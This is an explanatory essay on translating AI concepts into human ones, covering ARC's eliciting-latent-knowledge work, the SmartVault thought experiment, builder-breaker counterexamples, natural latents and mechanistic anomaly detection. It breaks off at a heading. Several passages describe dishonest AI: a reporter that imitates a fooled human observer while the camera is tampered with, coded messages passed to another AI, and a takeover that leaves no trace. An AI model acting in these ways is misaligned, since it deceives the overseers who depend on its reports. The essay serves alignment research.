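# Groundwork on translating AI concepts, to be done before AI research assistants take over the work

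## The problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones

Ontology identification is the problem of finding how the concepts in an AI's model of the world correspond to human concepts. AI researchers use *ontology* to mean the set of concepts with which a person or an AI represents the world. Most people's ontology includes tables, thefts and other people, and a chemist's also includes molecules. An AI that learns its model from data may end up with quite different concepts, in which case an instruction such as "keep the diamond in the vault" doesn't correspond to anything definite in the model. The model may well contain enough information to determine whether the diamond is in the vault, but if no part of it stands for "diamond" or "vault", a person has no obvious place to look for the answer.

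Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up the problem in the early 2010s. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of getting AI systems to do what people intend, wrote about it at length in 2021. Many researchers now expect AI research assistants to do most of the remaining work. These assistants are agents that propose ideas, run experiments and report results on a problem someone gives them. What people should do before handing the problem over depends on what the problem is, and two invented stories about diamonds explain most of it.

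### A goal written in carbon atoms

The older story comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who asked in *Diamond maximizer* (2015) how one would build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because the amount of it can be defined precisely as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. This goal can be stated without settling what humans value, so any remaining difficulty must have another source.

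One does remain, and Arbital's wiki page *Ontology identification problem* works through it with an example. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent represents the world as a collection of atoms, and it encodes a carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds with. The programmers write a goal that counts the type-6 objects whose list holds exactly four other type-6 objects. This would work in a universe of indivisible atoms.

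Then the agent runs into evidence of nuclear physics. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along and would go on making diamonds, but nothing in the program makes the agent do this. The agent can only consider universes that consist of classical atoms, so it settles on the simplest such universe that fits the new data. That universe contains an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe around this imaginary computer, and it is hard to say what it would do in the real universe. Adding nuclear universes to the list of possibilities does not help by itself, because they contain no type-6 objects, so the goal gives them all the same value whatever the agent does.

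In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) called this problem an *ontological crisis*. It occurs when an agent replaces its ontology, and a goal stated in the old concepts is no longer well defined in the new ones.

The problem is more likely to start with a change in how the agent represents diamonds than with a discovery in physics. Arbital distinguishes two gaps in the programmers' knowledge. They might not know what diamond ultimately consists of, or they might know that and still not know where to find diamond in the agent's model. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. Each such change could break a goal that pointed at the old representation. Defining the goal by what the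 camera sees would not solve the problem, because an agent whose goal is pictures of diamonds can put pictures of diamonds in front of its own camera.

Even a successful repair involves a choice that the original goal doesn't settle. Once the agent's model contains neutrons, someone or something has to decide whether carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts towards the total. The answer hardly matters for diamonds, but the same kind of decision comes up for a concept like "person".

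Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, argued in the comments under the Arbital page that the difficulty seemed to come from using diamonds as the example. Diamond is so easy to define, he said, that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the agent's world model, which everyone already agreed would not work for real goals. An agent that had learned from its perceptions what a word such as "programmer" refers to could presumably use the same mechanism again after its model of physics changed. He granted that there was some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world. His objection seems right for hand-written definitions, but the story that he and two colleagues published six years later uses only labelled examples, and the difficulty returns there in another form.

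### The SmartVault

When ARC announced its first technical report, it said the core difficulty is learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and actuators and built to protect a diamond from theft. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work out how to operate the actuators, so an AI does it. The core of the AI is a *predictor*. It takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would show if the SmartVault carried out those actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage gets a high rating.

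Some of those actions will be far too complicated for a person to follow. A sequence may get a high rating because it stops a robber, swaps the diamond for a fake, or leaves the camera showing a diamond that has gone, and the footage looks the same in each case. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a more capable system may find ways around those too, and partly because it seems a poor arrangement to keep adding sensors to guard against the security system itself.

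They propose to ask the AI. If the predictor can forecast what a tampered camera will show, its calculations must account for the tampering somewhere. So they attach a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training a reporter to answer honestly is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK.

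The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. Researchers let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can see everything that happens. People answer questions about what happened, and researchers train the reporter to give the same answers, hoping that it stays honest on cases people cannot follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

Seeing how this can fail requires an assumption about how the predictor works inside. Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net, but different ones. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables whose arrows point to it. Given the observed values of some variables, the net determines how probable each value of the remaining variables is. Statisticians call this calculation inference.

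The predictor takes the first part of the footage and the action sequence as given, infers its other variables, and from these predicts the second part of the footage. The human labeler sees both parts of the footage and the actions, infers the variables in the human net, and uses the relevant ones to answer the question. Two quite different reporters can learn to reproduce those answers.

The *direct translator* converts the values the predictor has inferred for its own variables into values for the human's variables. If the predictor's variables represent a robber leaving with the diamond, the translator sets the human variable for the diamond's location to "gone", regardless of what the footage shows.

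The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions. It works out what a human would conclude from them and gives that answer, which is true whenever the human would have been right.

| What happens | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | In the vault | In the vault | In the vault |
| A robber carries it out in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
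| A robber visibly sticks a photograph over the lens, then takes it | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber feeds the camera a flawless fake image, then takes it | In the vault | Gone | In the vault |

The first three rows can go into the training set with correct labels, but the fourth can't, because the only label available for it is the viewer's, which is mistaken. The two reporters give identical answers on every case that people can label correctly, so they get identical scores and training does not favor the honest one. If a few cases like the fourth are included with the viewer's mistaken label, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake.

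A SmartVault whose reporter is a human simulator is no safer than one with no reporter. The search for highly rated actions will still favour tampering whenever tampering produces camera footage that would fool the simulated viewer, and the reporter's answers will indicate that all is well.

The training process might still pick the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing rules out the human simulator, and they devote most of their report to looking for something that would. A later result confirms that the worry does not depend on the details of the vault. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, but they have no measurement of sunshine, so their feedback cannot depend directly on whether the sun was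 out. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not give a probability of failure, and it does not rule out methods that examine what happens inside the AI.

The proof also generously assumes that developers and the AI share a model of the environment. In Friedl and colleagues' formal set-up, every question names a variable in that model, so there is nothing to translate. Even then, honest reporting is hard to guarantee. When developers and the AI have different variables, someone must also define what an honest answer would be.

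The Bayes nets are a simplification, and Christiano and colleagues expect any real model to be much messier. They argue for starting with Bayes nets because a method that fails on a simple predictor shouldn't be trusted on a messier one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on language models rather than Bayes nets, still uses the names of the two reporters to explain the gap between what a model represents and what a human judge would infer.

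### What a translation looks like

The direct translator depends on a *translation*, a rule that computes the value of a human concept from the AI's internal state. The simplest translation in Christiano and colleagues' report is for the diamond's location. The human has a single variable for it, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor instead has one variable for each position (x, y, z) in space, whose value is whatever is at that position.

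A short function connects the predictor's positions to the human's options. It goes through the positions one by one, finds the one that holds the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers those coordinates, and returns that option. Suppose the predictor's footage shows the diamond on its pedestal, but the predictor's position variables place the diamond outside the country. The function returns "out of the country" because it doesn't use the footage.

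The example is easier than it may seem because one of the predictor's values is already "diamond". If the value were "carbon atom" instead, the function would have to count bonds, as in Yudkowsky's definition. It would be much longer if the predictor used quantum fields instead of atoms. Even in the simple version, "inside a robber's pack" is awkward because the pack moves, so the function must locate it before checking what is in it.

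Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they have no precise account of what these functions should do in general, or why they should exist at all. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so a translation could go from the AI's net to reality and from there to the human's. But good predictions do not determine what is inside a model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that agree on every prediction about what they can observe but explain the observations with different hidden variables. Its theorems give conditions under which one agent's hidden variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's, and show that, without further constraints, no more general conditions would guarantee this. Whether a trained AI's concepts and the ones people care about come close to meeting these conditions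 is an empirical question.

### Three ways for concepts to differ

ARC uses "ontology identification" to mean the special case of ELK in which the AI's model takes the form of inference in a probabilistic model and the main challenge is finding how that model corresponds to the human one. Christiano and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch that could make the correspondence hard to find.

- **Lower-level concepts.** People think in terms of solid objects and fluids, and the AI's model has only atoms. Or people have the standard model of particle physics and the AI has vibrating strings. Yudkowsky's diamonds belong here.
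- **Higher-level concepts.** The AI makes long-range forecasts from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, and never represents what any individual person believes or wants. A question about one person's wishes then has no ready-made answer in the model, although the principles imply something about it.
- **Messy concepts.** The AI's model is neither more detailed nor more abstract than the human one, and parts of it may not be anything a person would call an abstraction. It might mix rules of thumb about how to reason with beliefs about the world, or work directly from a tangle of correlations that has no hierarchy.

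"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (ELK) uses mismatches in basic physics for most of its worked examples, though its authors think such mismatches are unlikely in practice and would probably be among the easier ones to translate. They worry far more about messy concepts, because researchers who looked inside the large language models of the time found some structures they could recognise and a great many they could not. They also allow that such models may think mostly in human concepts that nobody has located yet. In 2021, they could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

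This makes it harder to make progress by experiment. People can check a translation method on a model of atoms because they can write out the correct translation, but they mostly can't do that for a messy model.

### Groundwork

Christiano and colleagues sought a training method that works however the AI represents the world. This kind of search is called *worst-case theory*. They also gave a reason to do some of the work early even if the search fails. If AI systems will one day have the job of finding better alignment methods, work done in advance helps people judge whether the job is feasible and makes it easier to delegate to systems that may have uneven abilities and need close oversight.

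"Groundwork" here means three parts of that advance work. The first is a problem statement that defines a translation and a failure precisely enough for an assistant to work from. The second is a set of *test systems*, models or simulations for which people have already independently established the correct translation, or at least the correct answers. The third is a set of *acceptance criteria*, conditions that people set beforehand and that a translation must meet before anyone relies on it.

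In the SmartVault example, the natural criterion for a reporter would be agreement with human labels. An assistant told to find a reporter that meets this criterion could return a human simulator that matches every label, and nobody checking it against those labels would notice.

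## Trying to solve the whole problem in advance

People could avoid handing an ill-prepared problem to AI assistants by solving it themselves first. ARC set out to do this in 2021. Christiano and colleagues searched, mostly on paper, for a way of training reporters that works for any predictor, including one whose concepts no person would recognise. They didn't find such a method, but they produced a series of plausible ones and identified a specific way each could fail. One of these failures would occur even if people had honest AI assistants to help them.

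### The builder and the breaker

ARC's researchers search by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes an imaginary world in which the proposal might go wrong, mostly by describing how the predictor works inside. The builder then says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder may then object that the world is implausible or contradicts itself, in which case the breaker has to supply more detail. If the objection holds, the breaker has to describe a new world, and otherwise the builder has to propose a new method.

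The SmartVault story was one round of this game. The builder proposed training on questions that people can answer with confidence, and the breaker replied with a counterexample that used two different Bayes nets and a human simulator.

The breaker's world only has to be possible, not likely, but the reporter's answer in it has to be plainly wrong even though the predictor had the right information. The game can end with a method that seems to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a world where every method anyone can think of fails. The second outcome would cast doubt on whether honest reporting is always achievable.

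This is a strange standard to adopt when existing AI systems already have problems that need attention, but Christiano and colleagues adopt it because they worry about timing. A method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might fail on the more capable systems that soon follow, especially if it depends on people recognizing when an AI is deceiving them. Clear warnings might come only when the danger is close, and fast progress would leave little time to invent a replacement. Working on the worst case also saves time, because a researcher can reject many methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one. Some of the failures may not appear in experiments while models are too weak to produce them.

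Many machine learning researchers told ARC that such theoretical work lacks good feedback. Christiano and colleagues share the concern in general but think their game provides enough feedback, because the players can always make a method or a counterexample more precise if someone doubts it. That seems right for showing that a method fails, but it gives less assurance that a method works, since someone may still find a counterexample.

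### Labels from the person who did it

In the SmartVault, every label came from somebody watching the footage. Suppose instead that a person operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the observers, and then supplies the labels. Say the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the observer now disagrees with the operator's label, while the direct translator agrees with it.

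The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a far more diligent observer, who checks for all hundred flaws. A person thought of the plan, so a person who checked everything would discover it, and so this reporter matches the operator's labels. The reporter fails later, when the AI uses something people have no concept for. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that uses a fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to a person.

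### Honest assistants and the cost of explaining

If the trouble is that people don't know enough, AI assistants could teach them. The assistants would propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until people understood the transistor attack too. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science", a term they also use for ordinary learning from books and arguments. A human operator with such help could carry out much subtler tampering and label it correctly.

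An obvious objection is that the assistants might mislead people. Researchers have proposed ways to prevent this, mostly by breaking a task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues doubt that these proposals are complete but assume, for the sake of argument, that the proposals work. The strategy still fails even when the assistants do science as well as they can and honestly describe what they find.

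It fails because it takes too many resources. The predictor learned by *gradient descent*, the standard way of training neural networks, in which a program repeatedly makes small adjustments that reduce the network's errors. These adjustments need not correspond to anything a scientist would recognise as a discovery. For some kinds of knowledge, gradient descent may take far fewer resources than finding things out in a form that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful AlphaFold could well take fewer resources than training a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

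Suppose that training the SmartVault's predictor takes 100 units of computation, and that teaching people everything the predictor has learned would take 10,000. If the developers can use only 10 units for the teaching, the assistants will stop long before they finish. People will know much more than before, and they will label every training case correctly as far as they or their assistants can tell. But a reporter that reasons like a very well-informed person will also match all those labels. When the AI later tampers with the camera in a way the assistants never explained, this reporter will report that the diamond is safe.

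This counterexample matters for any plan to leave ontology identification to assistants, but it applies to only one of the jobs they might do, which is trying to explain to people whatever the predictor knows. An assistant could instead look for a general method of training honest reporters, which it would need to find only once, however much each new predictor knows. Somebody would still have to decide whether the method works, and the counterexample rules out the most natural test, having well-informed people check the reporter's answers. Making the assistants honest doesn't solve this, because they are already honest in the example.

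The argument also depends on how much developers are willing to pay. Christiano and colleagues require a method that costs only a little more than training the same AI without safeguards, and ideally the extra cost should grow more slowly than the training cost, because developers have an incentive to use a cheap unsafe method if the safe one is expensive. But a developer prepared to spend 10,000 units would avoid this particular failure.

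They claim only that such a gap in the resources needed is plausible, and they don't measure it. In a footnote, they acknowledge that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They suspect that science would win if the mismatch were in basic physics, because scientists could track how the new structures produce the old ones. The argument is a good reason not to count on assistants explaining everything, but it doesn't show that they won't be able to.

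### Taking over the predictor's model

If gradient descent is much more efficient than science, people could try to use it to improve their own understanding. In a speculative proposal called *imitative generalization*, a program searches through possible changes to the human model of the world for the one that lets people make the best predictions. People then adopt that change and use the new model to label the training cases.

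This would work if the search added a theory of transistors and kept the concepts "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. In the worst case, though, the best model doesn't include diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the footage very well, but it's not clear how they would label anything except the footage.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of the universe. In their example, aliens who are simulating our world give us the program, a computer that can run it, and software that turns its output into video. Discovering the program by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but matching parts of it to familiar objects might take only a few years, because people could watch it run and the right match might be obvious once somebody thought of it.

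They are not satisfied with "might be obvious". They still lack an acceptance criterion, and want to describe how people would recognise a correct match for any Bayes net they might be given, even if the procedure were far too slow to use.

### Penalties for the dishonest reporter

So far the builder has tried to improve the labels. The builder can also penalise reporters during training for some suspicious property of how they arrive at their answers, so that when two reporters match every label, training favours the one with the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues try several such properties.

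A penalty on complexity should favour the translator when the predictor is small. A human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world, whereas a translator for questions about diamonds needs only a rule for finding diamonds in the predictor. But the translator's rule gets longer as the predictor's model becomes less like the human one, while the human simulator stays the same size. For example, the rule for counting the people in a room is fairly short if the predictor represents solid bodies, longer if it represents atoms, and longer still if it represents fields. Past some point the translator is the more complex of the two, and the penalty favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

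**Computation time.** To answer even one question, a human simulator must work out what a person would conclude from the footage, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up is also slow if the answer is spread over trillions of variables, and simulating a person is slow only when the question is hard for a person to reason about. Extremely hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says, don't help because the translator couldn't answer them either. Christiano and colleagues found favoring faster computation much more hopeful than the earlier approaches. They could not rule out that the translator would always be faster on some well-chosen set of training questions.

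**Use of late variables.** The predictor computes the footage last. A translator can read off the diamond's location before that, but a human simulator has to wait for the footage, so the builder penalises reporters that rely on the later stages of the calculation. The breaker replies with a case in which a robber first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and goes through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, the viewer is certain to think the diamond is safe, though the predictor may not yet have computed whether the robber takes it. A reporter can therefore answer sooner than a translator by reporting "safe" once the predictor has established either that the diamond is safe or that the viewer will believe it is.

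**Working with many predictors.** A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check whether variables 38 and 187 are equal, which would mean nothing in a predictor built differently. A human simulator needs only the footage and would work with almost any predictor, so the builder penalises reporters for this. A human simulator can avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and producing nonsense if it isn't. This check adds little complexity when the predictor is easy to describe, such as a model of many atoms that all obey the same few laws.

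**Inconsistency.** People can compare the reporter's answers about two scenes that are nearly identical, except that tampering is visible in only one. If the reporter mentions tampering only where a viewer could see it, something is wrong. Keeping false stories consistent across many such comparisons might be harder than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspect that consistent false stories nearly always exist, since otherwise consistency checks would be enough to establish the truth. They also suspect that the difficulty of finding such stories depends mainly on the human model, so with a big enough predictor, lying would still be easier than telling the truth. They call this argument "very far from watertight".

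Several of these counterexamples need a predictor that is enormous compared with the human model. The penalties might work well on predictors of moderate size, and Christiano and colleagues expected that their best guess at a practical method at the time would use many of the same ideas. The main drawback of worst-case theory is that it can reject a method for failing on a strange, imagined AI, even if the method would work on every AI anyone will build.

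### The prize and the forecast

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. It received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. ARC gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if the judges thought it overcame every counterexample ARC had listed. The judges then produced new counterexamples to the winners. The table gives four of the main ideas, not all of which won prizes.

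| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward the reporter when its answers help another AI with some task | True answers contain useful information | The reporter passes coded messages to the other AI in answers that people can't check |
| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's internal state barely changes | A human simulator changes its answer abruptly once a trick becomes too quick for the camera to catch | The predictor may store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning |
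| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A small update may be enough to keep an honest reporter honest | A predictor may develop a completely new way of making predictions, and translating it may be harder than simulating a person |
| Train the reporter in simulations where people know the truth | The labels are right even when the footage is misleading | Simulations may differ too much from the real world for the honesty to carry over |

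The judges object that simulations would not be enough to *train* a reporter for the real world. People can still use simulations to identify a bad method, because if a method produces dishonest reporters where people know the truth, they have no reason to trust it elsewhere.

Most submissions explored ideas that ARC had already considered. The judges wrote that they had underestimated how much different people's proposals would converge. ARC may have already covered most of the obvious approaches, or people who had just read the same long report may have tended to think alike.

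When Christiano and colleagues published their report in December 2021, they were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to solving the problem or understand clearly what makes it difficult. Christiano himself was more cautious, giving perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the whole picture. By the end of 2022, ARC's researchers had neither solved the problem nor settled on a world that defeats every possible method. They turned instead to the question of why neural networks behave as they do.

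### From reporters to explanations

The new question is still about the vault. Normally the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be there. With a rigged camera, it forecasts the same footage for a different reason. If people had an explanation of why the predictor's forecasts are normally right, they could notice when a forecast came about in some other way, without having to find the part of the predictor that represents diamonds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. A post on its blog describes the aim of its research as combining mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, with formal verification, which proves properties of programs.

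This only makes sense if the explanations exist. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* bases the hope that they do on a remark by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if somebody discovered that the digit 3 makes up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would refuse to believe that this was an accident and would look for a reason. A trained network that makes far fewer errors than a random one is a coincidence of this kind.

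The principle is too vague to prove or refute, so ARC stated a precise version for *reversible circuits*. These are circuits of simple logic gates in which the output determines the input. The precise version concerns circuits that turn a string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits and in which, unusually, no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros.

A short calculation shows how odd this is. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings more or less at random, each of these inputs has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. The probability that none of them does is about

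(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 there are about a million such inputs, and about a thousand of them should produce an output with ten final zeros. The chance that none does is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits do have the property, and the reason is obvious for the simplest one. It flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that whenever a circuit has the odd property, there is a reason that can be written down briefly. More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short string of advice. For every circuit with the odd property, some advice makes the program accept, while for 99% of random circuits, no advice does. Trying inputs one by one would be too slow, because for n = 100 it would take around 2¹⁰⁰ attempts to find even one output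 with the final zeros in an ordinary circuit.

The figure of 99% makes the conjecture much easier to believe. If the program had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. ARC says it would like to know if the conjecture is wrong, because its researchers might then lose faith that neural networks have explanations and change direction.

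### Estimates that don't rely on samples

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) presents a more practical version of the same idea. The goal is to find a better way than random sampling to understand what a network outputs. To learn how often a network makes mistakes, people normally run it on a random sample of inputs and count. This misses failures that are too rare to appear in the sample or that appear only when nobody is testing.

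The alternative from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to work out how the network will behave from its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The *matching sampling principle* is the hypothesis that, for any network design, some "mechanistic" estimate of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

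The account illustrates the rule by estimating what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If somebody checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do, sampling gives an estimate of 52%, on the assumption that the other numbers are like the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that even and odd counts should be about equally common. The 1,000 results change its estimate only for those 1,000 numbers, so the overall estimate stays extremely close to 50%. If this turns out to be badly wrong, ARC's researchers would expect to find a reason, and they would add it to the estimator as advice.

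ARC has results of this kind for simple networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies wide multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights. It reports that a method which tracks how each layer transforms the distribution of inputs beats sampling at estimating the average error. The paper also conjectures that a mechanistic method can match *any* way of estimating, provided it has a record of how the network was trained. If so, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

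Random networks haven't learned anything, so they have no concepts to translate. The real test is trained networks, where there has been little progress. Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in a reply under his announcement, *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. In the announcement itself, he says it's very likely that good explanations exist, but he gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' labour obsolete. This isn't comparable with his 50% estimate from 2021, which was about whether a solution exists at all.

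The worst-case standard has also changed since 2021, when the breaker could choose almost any predictor. The builder now also gets to see how the predictor was trained. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the code except what running it would reveal. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

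ARC does not expect people to be able to read these explanations, which affects how the explanations could help with ontology identification. Christiano says that an explanation of a chess program would never include the statement that the program is "trying" to win. People would instead ask for the probability of a win, and the estimate would drop in games where the program wasn't trying. To detect an AI that is trying to seize power, they would ask how likely it is that something would look terribly wrong if they investigated. Asking about things people would observe avoids a good deal of translation. Christiano concedes that it can't deal with an AI whose takeover would leave nothing for investigators to find. This is the same problem as the rigged camera. To handle it, he wants to refer to the causes of what people observe as well as to the observations, which he says will need philosophical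 work.

### Concepts that any good model must contain

ARC looked for a method that works for every predictor. Wentworth and Lorell instead ask which *concepts* have a translation whatever the predictor is like, and they answer this under some assumptions.

The two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They predict a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, which could be measurements from two different places. For our purposes, Alice is the human and Bob is the AI. Alice wants to be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, without knowing anything about how Bob's model works.

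Two conditions matter. The first is *mediation*, which means that the hidden variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have to do with each other. Once its value is fixed, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ),

where Λ is the hidden variable. If X₁ and X₂ are two rolls of a die that may be loaded, the bias of the die satisfies this condition. *Redundancy* means that each observation is enough on its own to determine the hidden variable. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any patch shows the colour.

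Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a *natural latent*. Temperature is their standard example. When a gas has settled to an even temperature, either of two well-separated portions is enough to determine that temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion gives no further information about the motion in the other.

The theorem applies when both agents' hidden variables satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent.

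In the exact case, Alice can compute her variable from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone because it is redundant, and the two results always agree. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so the two results are independent too. Two independent quantities that always agree can't vary, because if one varied, the other would sometimes fail to match it. Alice's variable therefore has only one value for each value of Bob's, so it is a function of Bob's variable.

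To see why redundancy is necessary, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his hidden variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ too.

Wentworth and Lorell also give an example in which translation is possible in one direction only. Somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Bob's hidden variable is the bias, and Alice's is whether the coin mostly lands heads. Unless the bias is very close to one half, either batch will almost certainly give Alice her answer, so her variable is approximately redundant, and Bob's approximately determines it. Her answer doesn't determine the bias, though, since a coin that mostly lands heads might do so 60% or 90% of the time. Fortunately, an honest reporter only needs the translation from the AI's concepts to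 the human's.

The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, which is important because exact natural latents are rare. But even approximate natural latents don't always exist. The two agents also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂, and in their predictions about X₁ and X₂. The AI's hidden variable has to account for the whole connection between the observations, and it would take work to show that some part of a real network does this. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't show how to find it or how long it would be. The breaker could still propose an enormous predictor, for which the translation may be far more complex than a human simulator.

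A further difficulty is that redundancy fails in exactly the vault case where people most need the reporter. If X₁ and X₂ are the pictures from two cameras, and a robber can feed flawless fakes to both, neither picture determines whether the diamond is in the room. The observations would have to include something the robber can't fake, and people would need good reason to think that they and the AI agree about it.

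Wentworth and Lorell point out that in practice concepts seem to converge quite well. Small children learn a new word from a few examples, and researchers find recognisable structures in neural networks. If most of the concepts people care about are close to natural latents, much of what ARC worried about in 2021 may be rare. But the theorem gives no estimate of how many of them are.

### What unfinished theory hands on

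The counterexamples are the easiest part of this work to reuse. The prize judges already used them to screen entries. A person or AI assistant who proposes a penalty on late variables can check in a few minutes whether the cautious robber counterexample defeats it. If not, a new counterexample is worth looking for. Passing these tests doesn't show that a method works, but running them keeps people from spending months on a method with a known flaw.

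Definitions are useful because they turn vague questions into ones researchers can investigate. For example, it is hard to investigate whether an AI shares our concept of temperature. But after choosing a set of observations, a researcher can calculate how much uncertainty about the temperature remains after seeing each one, and how strongly the observations still depend on one another once the temperature is fixed.

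Conjectures let people outside the original group contribute. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), which appeared soon after the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its conjecture, sets out to prove that a plausible extra assumption would make the conjecture stronger. ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts machine learning contests, have also opened a competition for better estimates of what random networks output.

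Problems of the second kind are easy to divide up. The researcher from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests that one academic could take transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and another could take a system from physics, and each could look for an estimator that beats sampling. An AI assistant could do this too, and ARC's own researchers already use AI heavily. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the programme that would help most with the rigged camera, but it can't be divided up this way yet. According to the same researcher, nobody has stated it as a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside while it tries to understand why networks perform well at all.

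## What AI research assistants do with a problem handed to them

ARC and AIcrowd's competition scores every entry, so an entrant can tell whether a new estimator beats the last one without knowing why ARC wants it. During 2026, several groups tested how far AI agents could get with research problems they were given. The agents outdid experienced researchers within days or even hours when a program could score the results. On open-ended questions, they handled the engineering well but drew poor conclusions from their work.

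### A weak teacher and a strong student

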